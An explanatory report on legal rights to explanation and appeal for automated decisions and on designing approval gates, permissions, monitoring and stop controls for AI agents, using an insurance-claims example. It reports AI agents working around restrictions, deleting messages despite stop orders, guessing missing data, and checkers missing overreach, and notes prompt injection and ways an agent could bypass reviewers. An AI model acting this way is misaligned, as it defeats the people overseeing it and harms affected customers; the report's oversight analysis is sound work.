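Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a human made the decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, including credit scoring systems. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

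Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a bank that uses a high-risk AI system to assess loans could owe a refused applicant an explanation even if a loan officer properly decides every case. The article does not entitle her to a review of the decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so solely automated refusals are left mostly to the GDPR. The main duties for these systems don't start until December 2027, and it is unclear how useful the right will be before then.

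### Appeals in California and Colorado

In California, a business can offer a human appeal in place of an opt-out. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that people can also ask how the system processed their information and what output it produced. The right to correct data comes from the state's privacy law, not the ADMT regulations, so an applicant with a false entry on her record may have to make one request to correct it and another to appeal.

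Colorado lets people ask for a review in more cases than Britain or California does. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the state's earlier AI law before that law took effect. The new law applies when a system's output is more than a minimal factor in a decision and affects the outcome. If an officer seriously considers a score before refusing an application, the refusal can fall outside the British and Californian rules, but in Colorado the applicant could still ask for a review.

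After an adverse outcome, the business has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it. The person can then ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and for someone to reconsider the decision. That reviewer must be trained, consider the available primary evidence, have authority to override the result and "not default to the system output". The right to correction does not extend to scores or predictions, so an applicant can correct her income but not the score based on it. A business may withhold trade secrets if it tells her so, whereas in the EU an authority or court would have to weigh that claim.

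The right to a review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a lender might argue that 12 minutes of an officer's time is too much for a £300 loan. To limit this excuse, draft rules list factors for judging what is reasonable and presume in favour of a review in some cases, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Where feasible, the reviewer would have to be independent of the original decision-maker and able to work without the system's help, which should reduce automation bias. Ogletree, another law firm, reports that businesses would also have to suspend the adverse outcome, where possible, while they correct wrong data.

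Some of the draft notices would be more useful than others. In one sample by the Colorado Attorney General (2026), a bank tells a customer that it has sent her debt to collections because of inferences from her location, credit score and payment history. She cannot tell which of the three mattered or what would have changed the result. In another, an organisation tells a home buyer that her income is above a programme's $75,000 limit, a claim she can check against her payslips.

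The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its rules were still in draft at a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve more months. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding. People cannot sue under the act, so someone whose request for a review goes unanswered depends on the attorney general's office to enforce it.

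A lawsuit adds to the uncertainty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes a federal court order that bars enforcement until two weeks after the court rules on an injunction sought by the AI company xAI. The order also covers violations of the replacement law during that period.

### What a 60% success rate does not reveal

Suppose the bank automatically refuses 3,000 applicants in a day, 150 of them appeal, and 90 of those appeals succeed. The people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, so the 60% success rate does not show how many of all the refusals were wrong, or whether the appeals process catches most of the mistakes. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that the reviewers judge every appeal correctly.

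| Who appeals | Wrong refusals among the 2,850 who don't | Wrong refusals in total | Share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with a good case | 57 (2%) | 147 | 4.9% |
| People with a good case, but many of them don't | 285 (10%) | 375 | 12.5% |
| People with good and bad cases alike | 1,710 (60%) | 1,800 | 60% |

The success rate is the same in every row. People who know that the bank made a mistake have more reason to appeal, which makes the last row unlikely. But others whose cases may be just as strong don't appeal because they don't understand the letter, need the money sooner or, like many people in the Dutch regulator's survey, have never heard of the right.

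The bank can estimate how many unchallenged refusals were wrong by reviewing a random sample of them. At 12 minutes each, 200 files would take 40 hours. If 20 of them were wrong, the best estimate would be 285 wrong refusals a day among people who did not appeal, with a plausible range of about 190 to 425. Even the low end is twice the number corrected on appeal. The bank should reverse any mistake it finds without waiting for the applicant to ask.

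The success rate is also a poor target. Suppose clearer letters increase the number of appeals from 150 to 600 a day, of which 240 succeed. The rate falls from 60% to 40%, even though the bank corrects 150 more mistakes a day. A very low rate could mean either that the model is accurate or that reviewers defer to it. The bank could find out which by planting known errors among the appeals.

### Cheaper for the bank, later for the applicant

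Review on request uses the bank's time efficiently. In the table's middle row, 150 appeals take 30 hours and correct 90 mistakes, or 20 minutes per mistake. Checking all 3,000 refusals before the letters went out would take 600 hours, or 96 minutes per mistake even if officers spotted all 375. But relying on appeals leaves 285 of those mistakes in place.

Applicants also know things that nobody at the bank does. An officer who reviews the file before the decision may have no way to discover that a missed payment belongs to a stranger with the same name. The applicant would recognise the mistake immediately if the decision letter mentioned the payment. For errors like this, a good explanation and an easy appeal may work better than an earlier review.

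However, part of the saving comes from shifting work to the applicants the bank refused. If an appeal takes two hours to prepare, 150 applicants spend a total of 300 hours a day, while the bank spends 30. Applicants with irregular jobs or poor English may need much longer, and the software may misread their records most often.

A successful appeal may also come too late to prevent a loss, such as the income a driver misses while suspended. The GDPR provides a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules, but a mistaken decision isn't always a breach, and the person would have to make a separate claim.

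Relying on appeals is therefore most reasonable when the person can recognise the mistake and the organisation can fully undo it. A wrongly refused increase in a credit limit will often meet both conditions. But Bygrave's satisfied customer had no reason to suspect a mistake, and an organisation cannot fully undo a candidate's rejection once the job has been filled. In cases like these, a person should review the decision before it takes effect, or the organisation should delay its effect while there is still time to appeal. Delay can cost money, however, because a council that keeps paying a benefit during an appeal will sometimes pay money it cannot recover.

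## Limits on what an AI agent may do alone

An organisation that gives work to an AI agent has to decide beforehand what the agent may do alone, because an appeal comes too late to prevent many losses. The agent's autonomy boundary separates the actions it may take alone from those that need a person's involvement or are forbidden.

### One insurance claim, step by step

Suppose a pipe bursts under a woman's kitchen sink and she claims £2,400 from her home insurer. The insurer's AI agent reads the claim, asks her for photographs and a plumber's report, obtains a fraud score from an outside firm, refuses payment and closes the file.

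The refusal is the step that most obviously needs human involvement. The ICO includes denial of insurance among the effects that controllers should consider when judging whether a decision is significant, and losing £2,400 would matter to most households. But each of the other steps could also decide the outcome of the claim.

The agent may make its first mistake when it reads the form. Suppose the policy covers sudden bursts but not slow leaks, and the customer has mentioned that the cupboard "smelled damp". If the agent records the cause as a gradual leak, every later step will be based on a cause the policy excludes. If the agent requests documents and closes the file when no report arrives within seven days, the deadline works as a refusal, even though the customer may simply be waiting for a plumber.

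The fraud score matters most if the agent refuses every claim that scores above 80. The score then determines the outcome and, as in the SCHUFA case, may itself be the decision under EU law. Even if a high score only starts an investigation, the delay could be significant for a family without a working kitchen. An apparently administrative step, such as closing the file, may mean that nobody looks at the plumber's report when it finally arrives.

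An approval gate is a point where a process stops until a person lets it continue. The insurer needs one before the refusal goes out and another before the agent closes any unpaid file. If a high fraud score has consequences of its own, such as the investigation, the insurer needs a third gate directly after the score.

The label "gradual leak" may not need a separate gate, because the reviewer at the refusal gate can correct it. To do so, she has to see the customer's own words and photographs and be able to send the claim back to the start. If her screen shows only "Gradual leak, fraud score 84, excluded", she is approving a decision the agent made several steps earlier.

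The French data protection authority (CNIL) and the country's AI and Digital Council (CIANum) share this concern. In *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), they find it difficult to judge how much real supervision exists when one task involves many actions and several agents. Their note is exploratory, according to Inside Privacy's *Automated Decision-Making*, so it does not set out what the CNIL will enforce.

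### Five ways to sort an agent's actions

An organisation can sort an agent's actions by their effect on people, how easy they are to reverse, how much money they involve, what data they require and whether they reach people outside the organisation. These criteria overlap with the risk factors in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

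Limits on what an agent may do alone should depend first on how the action affects people, because that effect determines which legal duties apply. The effect has little to do with the action's complexity. Changing a claim from "open" to "closed" alters one database entry but can affect the claimant, while a ten-page summary drafted for a claims handler affects nobody until she uses it.

Whether a decision can be reversed depends on whose position one considers. An insurer can reopen a wrongly refused claim in seconds, but it cannot undo the loan the customer took out to repair her kitchen. If it pays a claim by mistake, it may never recover the money, but the customer is no worse off. An insurer can therefore reasonably accept a higher risk of mistaken payments than of wrongful refusals.

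A limit on each payment does not control the total. If the agent may pay up to £500 alone, it could settle a £1,400 claim in three instalments. It could also pay £500 on each of 400 claims in a day, a total of £200,000. The insurer therefore needs a cap for each claim and another for each day.

The agent also needs much less data than the insurer holds. It doesn't need the medical records from a customer's travel claim two years ago to assess a burst pipe. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, advises against giving an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day. It also warns that agents may infer special category data that their task doesn't require. An unnecessary permission could therefore make a refusal subject to the stricter British rules for decisions based partly on such data.

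An agent that communicates with outsiders may disclose confidential information that can't be taken back, for example by emailing a plumber that the insurer suspects his customer of fraud. Documents from outsiders can also contain text that the agent treats as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Stability Solutions, a company in IMDA's case studies, gives its internal agents wide access to company information but limits its public-facing agent to a separate, selected set of data. Its employees also check messages from outsiders before the agent receives them.

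Dayos, a business software company in the same collection, sorted its IT support requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, mainly password resets and similar tasks, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates. Password resets are easier to classify than insurance claims, because the person who asked can tell immediately whether the reset worked.

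For the claims agent, the insurer might divide the actions like this.

| Class | What the agent may or may not do | How the insurer enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed alone | Read the claim and policy, check for missing documents, draft letters | Read-only access to this customer's current claim |
| Allowed with notice | Ask the customer for a standard document, pay a claim in full up to £500 | Fixed letter templates, caps per claim and per day, and a daily list for the claims team |
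| Needs approval | Refuse or reduce a claim, start a fraud investigation, close an unpaid file | The claims system accepts these actions only from a reviewer's own login |
| Forbidden | Change bank details, delete documents, open unrelated medical records, alter its own permissions | The agent's account has no access to these functions |

"With notice" means that the agent acts first and a named person learns of it soon enough to correct a mistake. This works when the agent requests the wrong document, because a handler can withdraw the request. It would not work for a refusal, because the customer might read the letter before the handler knows it was sent.

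As with automated loan approvals, the rules on ADM may still apply to the small claims that the agent pays alone.

### Why an instruction is a weak boundary

An insurer can write "Do not refuse a claim without approval" in the agent's instructions, or give the agent an account that cannot issue refusals. The instruction works only if the language model interprets and follows it correctly every time, while the restricted account blocks refusals even if the model misreads its instructions or a forged document overrides them.

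In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that the company's model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but an insurer should still assume that an agent may try to get around restrictions.

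In September, Anthropic assessed cybersecurity tests in which Claude models attacked real systems. It judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models kept pursuing their assigned exercises except when they tried to end the task. It considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The September findings alone would therefore be a poor guide to claims handling. The October report is more relevant because it also covers everyday work inside the company.

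IMDA prefers limits that the surrounding system enforces by fixed rules, especially for riskier actions. In one of its case studies, Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, then blocks and records anything outside it. The agent cannot leak salaries or bank details because it receives only reference numbers in their place.

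The insurer could use the same idea by issuing a credential that covers one claim, has a £500 limit and expires when the claim closes. It would also have to keep the agent out of its reviewers' accounts. Some agents can do whatever a person could do with an ordinary computer and browser. If such an agent worked in a reviewer's browser while she was logged in, it could press the approval button itself.

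Permissions also have gaps. An agent that cannot issue a refusal could keep asking the customer for more documents until she gives up. The insurer could address this by sending every claim that is still open after 30 days to a person, whatever reason the agent has recorded. If the agent can write free text, it could also email her that the policy does not cover leaks, which she would reasonably take as a refusal. The insurer can close this gap with fixed templates.

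Instructions remain useful where nobody can write an exact rule. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards may work best for risks that are hard to define. For example, a permission setting cannot detect that a customer seems distressed, but an agent can follow an instruction to pass such a customer's claim to a person. If the agent fails to notice the distress, the approval gates still apply.

### How the published schemes differ

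Researchers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea equipment. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels based on what the user does. The table applies these levels to the claims agent.

| Level | User's role | How a claim would proceed |
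|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A handler runs the claim and uses the agent for single tasks, such as summarising the plumber's report |
| 2 | Collaborator | The handler and agent share the work, and she can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and runs the claim but seeks the handler's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the handler only when it is stuck or needs her to approve an important action |
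| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the handler can only read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. An insurer can buy the most capable agent available and still run it at level 1. The insurer can make this point to a supplier who presents full autonomy as the natural result of a better model. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the same levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

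However, the names of levels can mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale, which describes the user's role, with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, which describes the AI's. In the earlier scale, a "consultant" is an AI that helps only when a person calls on it. For Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the person and the agent takes the lead, so an insurer that ordered a "consultant-level" agent could get either kind.

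A single level also fits the claims agent badly, because the insurer wants level 5 for checking documents and level 4 for refusals. The scale describes the agent's user, not the person whose claim the agent decides. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI. An agent could therefore run at level 4 with a second agent as its approver and refuse a claim without any human taking part.

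Singapore's framework comes closer to what the insurer needs, because IMDA separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the actions its tools and permissions allow. An agent that can pay, refuse and email needs tight limits even if a handler watches every step, whereas one that can only read a single claim poses little danger even unsupervised. The framework also adapts Feng and colleagues' scale into four degrees of human involvement. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

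The ICO focuses more on duties to the person affected. An organisation whose agent makes decisions about people must consider how those decisions affect them, how to inform them and how they can contest the result. The ICO also found that an agent's design, including its tools and data, changes how data protection law applies. Its report offers no scale of autonomy, and Inside Privacy notes that the report expressly says it is not guidance.

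The insurer could use the five levels to describe a handler's role at each step, Singapore's framework to set permissions, and the ICO's questions to focus on the customer. None of them identifies the step at which the insurer's agent decides a claim, so the insurer has to work that out by following real claims through the process.

### When one agent hands work to another

Many organisations divide a task among several agents. This can narrow each agent's permissions. For example, an agent that only checks photographs needs no access to payments. But authority can widen when the agents pass work to each other.

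Suppose the claims agent may pay up to £500 and a payments agent, which serves the whole company, may pay up to £10,000. The claims agent requests £2,400 for the burst pipe, and the payments agent pays it because the sum is within its limit. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, but no person has approved the payment, as should have been required. Data can leak in the same way, for instance if the claims agent cannot open medical records but can get a summary of them from the fraud agent.

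IMDA recommends that an agent's authority should generally be non-transferable and time-limited, and that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. In the example, the £500 limit should be passed on with the claim, so that the payments agent applies whichever limit is lower. IMDA acknowledges that this is difficult with current identity systems when an agent acts for several people or creates further agents to help it.

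A mistake can also become more credible as it passes from one agent to another. The claims agent misreads the date on the plumber's report and records that the pipe had leaked since March. The fraud agent compares this with the customer's account, finds a contradiction and raises her score. A third agent then drafts a refusal that cites the long leak and the high score. The reviewer sees two apparently independent reasons that both come from the same misread date.

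The ICO calls the spread of invented or misinterpreted facts between agents "cascading hallucinations". IMDA suggests limiting the memory that agents share and having them exchange structured data instead of free text. A field for the date of the leak would not stop the misreading, but the field could include a link to the source page for the reviewer to open.

Responsibility can also become unclear, especially if the insurer built the claims agent, rents the payments agent and buys fraud scores from a third company. The ICO considers an organisation responsible for how it uses personal data and says it cannot pass the blame to an agent. CNIL and CIANum agree that someone must be identifiable as the controller, but expect it to become harder to divide duties between controllers and the firms that process data for them. Spain's data protection authority wants the controller to record every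 third party involved and its role, according to Mondaq.

CNIL and CIANum propose a log for each task that shows which data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, what they exchanged and in what order. The insurer could use such a log to trace the refusal to the misread date. Otherwise, it might spend weeks arguing with the fraud-score firm about a score that was reasonable given the data the firm received.

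### Fixed boundaries or measured performance

Tight limits can make an agent much less useful. Some people the ICO consulted said that too little data and too few tools would severely restrict what agents can do, and others argued that wider access helps an agent learn and perform better. Feng and colleagues add that involving a person can make the result worse, for instance when the information is too complex for that person to follow.

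Requiring a handler to approve every small claim can cost more than it saves. Suppose the insurer receives 400 claims a day for £500 or less, and a handler needs three minutes to approve each payment. That takes 20 hours a day, which costs £600 at £30 an hour. If the agent wrongly pays 1% of these claims and each mistake costs £100 on average, handlers would save only £400 a day even if they caught every mistake. The insurer would do better to let the agent pay and check a sample afterwards.

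This argument depends on knowing the error rate. The insurer could measure it by having the agent propose payments for several weeks while handlers decide the same claims without seeing its proposals. Experienced staff would then settle the disagreements and check some of the claims where the agent and handlers agreed. If 300 carefully checked claims contained no mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 claims without a mistake.

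Feng and colleagues propose a similar test for whole tasks. Evaluators first run the agent without help. If it misses a chosen accuracy target, they repeat the task with increasing human involvement until it reaches the target. The least involvement it needs determines its level. They also suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that a new tool or working environment could invalidate the certificate.

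A good record on ordinary claims is little evidence of how the agent will act when something blocks it, which is the situation in which Claude went wrong in Anthropic's October report. The insurer's test should therefore include locked files, missing documents and requests above the payment limit. An agent that pays 3,000 claims correctly but looks for a way around a locked file should not get wider permissions.

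An agent's success at one kind of action does not justify letting it perform another kind alone. Wrongly refusing a claim is a different mistake from wrongly paying one, because it harms the customer. An insurer in the EU also needs a legal exception to automate refusals, however accurate the agent becomes.

The case for widening an agent's limits based on its measured performance is therefore strongest for actions like small payments, where the insurer bears the loss and can count it. The insurer could raise the payment limit from £500 to £750 after a successful test, and return it to £500 whenever the supplier changes the model, until the agent passes again. Refusals should be the last actions the insurer considers letting the agent take alone, because a wrong refusal that the customer accepts never appears in the insurer's error count.

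## Approving, watching and stopping an agent while it works

The insurer can tell from the limits on the claims agent's actions where it needs a person, but not how she should take part while the agent works. She can approve each action, approve a plan at the start, monitor the agent and interrupt it, or wait for it to ask for help.

| Method | What the handler sees | What she can change | How it fails | Is she meaningfully involved in a refusal? |
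|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One proposed step at a time | Whether that step happens | Too many requests with too little context | Yes, if she properly reviews the refusal itself |
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | The method, before work starts | Mistakes happen after she has approved | Usually not |
| Monitoring | A live log or screen | Whether the agent continues | She isn't looking, or notices too late | No, unless she also decides the claim |
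| Answering the agent | The agent's question | The answer | The agent doesn't realise it should ask | Only if she decides the outcome |

Most of the research is on programmers who use coding agents. The results may not fully apply to insurance, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while a claims handler has no such test for a decision to refuse a claim.

### A thousand approvals a day

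Suppose one handler supervises 25 agents, and each needs 40 approvals a day. At 30 seconds each, the 1,000 approvals take 8 hours and 20 minutes, not counting breaks or other work.

The handler could decide faster. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated personal assistant. Those who had to allow or deny each of its 18 actions spent about eight seconds per action. At that speed, the handler would finish in a little over two hours. But Yan's participants allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages.

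Approval can also become a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of its requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers provides stronger evidence. The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, but their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, an effect known as approval fatigue. If the handler spent 30 seconds on each prompt, she would reach her fiftieth after 25 minutes. The testers were not working on their own projects, however, so they had less reason to care about the result.

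Poor approval prompts make this worse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask users to allow an action without giving any context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A claims handler asked to approve "Set status to C" would have the same difficulty. A prompt that read "Close this claim without paying" would show her the effect of approving it.

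If the insurer stopped requiring approval for each agent's 36 most routine requests, the handler would have 100 requests left and could spend five minutes on each in the same 8 hours and 20 minutes. But fewer prompts do not guarantee more careful decisions. Another group in Yan's study set standing rules and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because some of this group joined later without random assignment. The group had also chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later.

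The handler's approval of the refusal counts as meaningful involvement only if she reviews the claim as the ICO expects. Approving the earlier steps does not make up for a rushed decision at the end. If she spends eight seconds each on approving the request for photographs, the fraud check and the refusal, she may have had no real part in the decision.

### Approving the plan

For the burst pipe claim, the agent might propose to read the policy, ask for a plumber's report, get a fraud score and refuse the claim if the leak was gradual. A person could approve this plan once instead of approving dozens of smaller steps.

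People seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of action requests, though some may have rejected a plan because they preferred another method, not because they found a mistake. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of four forms of oversight with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based forms, but participants' ability to correct such actions once they were visible did not improve as much.

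*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error. The handler may approve "check the plumber's report" without knowing that the agent will later misread the date. *Waypoint* (2026) adds that a list of steps does not show which ones rest on guesses. If the plan included the line "I am treating 'smelled damp' as a sign of a slow leak", the handler could correct that assumption before it affected anything else.

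A good plan can also make bad work look better. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. When reviewing finished work, many of the developers treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done and judged the output by how good the plan seemed.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found in an experiment with 48 people that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred this to confirming only at the end. The insurer might have the handler confirm the cause of the leak before the agent requests a fraud score, because a mistake about the cause would make the later work useless.

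Approving an agent's plan will rarely count as meaningful involvement, because the handler approves it before she knows the facts of the claim. If one plan covers every claim, her role is much like that of the analysts who set the bank's minimum credit score. Her approval could count if the agent investigated first and proposed a refusal with the evidence attached, but she would then be reviewing the decision itself.

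### Watching and interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for fewer than 50 sessions let it act with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

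Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to actively monitoring them. This is plausible, but the company acknowledges that some newcomers may not yet have changed the default setting, which asked for approval, and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The interruption rate therefore does not measure how many harmful actions users prevented.

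Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from one company. The developers rarely watched their agents in real time and noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Some could not get an agent back on track by redirecting it, so they had to stop it and start again. The sample was small, but the interviews are a reason not to assume that everyone who turns off approvals is watching carefully.

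Monitoring becomes harder as the number of agents grows. A handler with 25 agents has at most 2.4 minutes an hour for each, while an agent can send a letter in a second. The insurer could give her more time by holding every outgoing letter for an hour.

Monitoring is a form of human oversight, but it does not involve the handler in each decision. A refusal she could have stopped but never looked at is still solely automated.

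### Waiting for the agent to ask

An agent that recognises when it is uncertain can save a person from watching everything it does. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

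The more serious problem is that an agent may guess when it should ask. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, participants had a web-browsing agent work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed. A claims agent could similarly guess when a leak began, then refuse payment based on that guess.

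A fixed rule for missing data would catch some of these cases. Separate software could also look for important choices that the agent did not mention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether such software can find these choices and point users to evidence they can check.

The handler also needs to be able to do more than approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service that lets a person either confirm a proposed action or take control to change its details and add context before the agent continues. This would let the handler change "gradual leak" to "burst pipe". If she could only reject the refusal, the agent might look for another exclusion and refuse the claim again. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) therefore recommends letting users specify whether they are denying one action or ruling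 out an entire approach.

The handler is meaningfully involved in refusing a claim if the agent refers the decision to her and she examines the evidence and decides. Checking whether a photograph is legible is not enough if the agent then refuses the claim by itself. Refusals that the agent never refers to her are solely automated, like the applications that fall below the bank's escalation threshold.

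### Evidence that does not come from the agent

An approver who relies on the agent's account of its work may only be checking whether that account is consistent. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent's log recorded that it had added three items to an online shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two items. The participant could have found the mistake by looking at the cart, but not by rereading the log.

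In a follow-up with 12 people, participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. They recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The designs were used on different tasks, so the gap is only suggestive. People found errors faster with a new interface that combined the designs' best features, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

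People can put effort into checking an agent's work and still miss a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The insurer should therefore show the handler the decisive evidence, such as the plumber's original report, and take it directly from the claims system, not from the agent.

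She also needs a log that the agent cannot edit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that an agent's actions may have effects that never appear in its finished code. Likewise, if the agent had emailed the plumber to accuse the customer of fraud, a well-written refusal letter would not reveal it, but the email system's own record would.

Human review can still stop serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 incident in which a human reviewer caught and refused a harmful code change from an agent in one of the institute's tests.

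### How to stop an agent safely

A stop control should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. An insurer needs a control that cuts off the agent's access to the claims, payment and email systems before the damage is done. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that when an agent asks only after an irreversible action, it notifies the person but gives her no control.

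Suppose the handler discovers that the agent has misread the date on the plumber's report. It has already recorded a gradual leak, requested a fraud score, emailed the plumber and prepared a refusal. She could stop it in four steps:

1. **Pause.** She blocks the agent's access, along with that of any other agents working on the claim, and holds all queued letters and payments. The system also suspends the customer's deadlines, so that the pause does not turn into a refusal.
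2. **Preserve the record.** The system saves the log, the documents and the current state of the claim before anyone changes them. If she corrected the date first, she might erase the evidence of what went wrong.
3. **Undo completed steps.** She works backwards, cancelling the refusal, discarding the fraud score and correcting the cause of the leak. She cannot recall the email to the plumber, so she sends a correction.
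4. **Hand over.** A named colleague receives the original documents, a list of what the agent did, what the handler has undone and what remains to do, and a deadline. The colleague starts from the customer's claim form, not from the agent's conclusion.

The insurer should then check other claims for the same mistake, because the agent may have misread dates all morning.

The third step is easier when the agent's actions can be reversed. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends favouring reversible actions, such as drafts and staged execution. If the agent can only draft letters and the system sends them at five o'clock, the handler can delete a bad letter before then.

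The insurer also has to plan for times when nobody is available. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that if a safety check blocks the agent three times in a row, or 20 times in total, the system stops the agent and asks a person. If the agent is running where it cannot ask anyone, the process ends. That may be enough for a program that formats code, but an insurance customer still needs an answer, so her claim has to go into a queue that a handler will open in the morning.

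### Replacing routine approvals with automated checkers

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most human approvals with a second AI system that checks the agent's actions beforehand. A quick filter screens each action that the standard rules have not already allowed, and the checker examines flagged actions more carefully. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. In tests, the checker was worse at catching overreach when it also received the agent's messages and the results of earlier actions.

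In the experiment with paid testers, the checker blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. It blocked 89% of them, including 800 that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed. Its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. But these results come from the company that sells the product, and they compare the checker with people reviewing quickly, not with careful experts.

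The checker did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, missing 17% of them, according to Anthropic's earlier engineering account. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. A claims checker could make a similar mistake by treating a manager's request to "clear the backlog" as permission to close unpaid claims. Anthropic says the system does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

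Results from one system may not apply to another. *No One Monitor Fits All* tested five models with five checking strategies and found that the best strategy depended on the model and the task. An insurer would have to test a checker on its own claims, and test it again whenever the model changed.

Sending every doubtful action to a person would bring back some of the original problem. In Yan's study, an automated reviewer flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people approved 46% of them when asked. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that too many referrals can tire the reviewer and reduce safety, and that a good system must limit referrals to resist attacks that flood the reviewer with requests. The insurer could cap the referrals each handler receives and pause agents that exceed the cap, so that excess requests are not approved automatically.

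Anthropic argues against laws requiring people to approve every action, because such rules add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather ask whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene. The evidence supports this position for routine steps. A handler who approves 1,000 small actions a day is likely to miss more than a well-tested checker would, and would have little time left for refusals.

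But an automated checker, however accurate, does not provide the human involvement that the law requires. If one AI system proposes a refusal and another approves it, the refusal is still solely automated, so the insurer has to follow the rules on automated decision-making.

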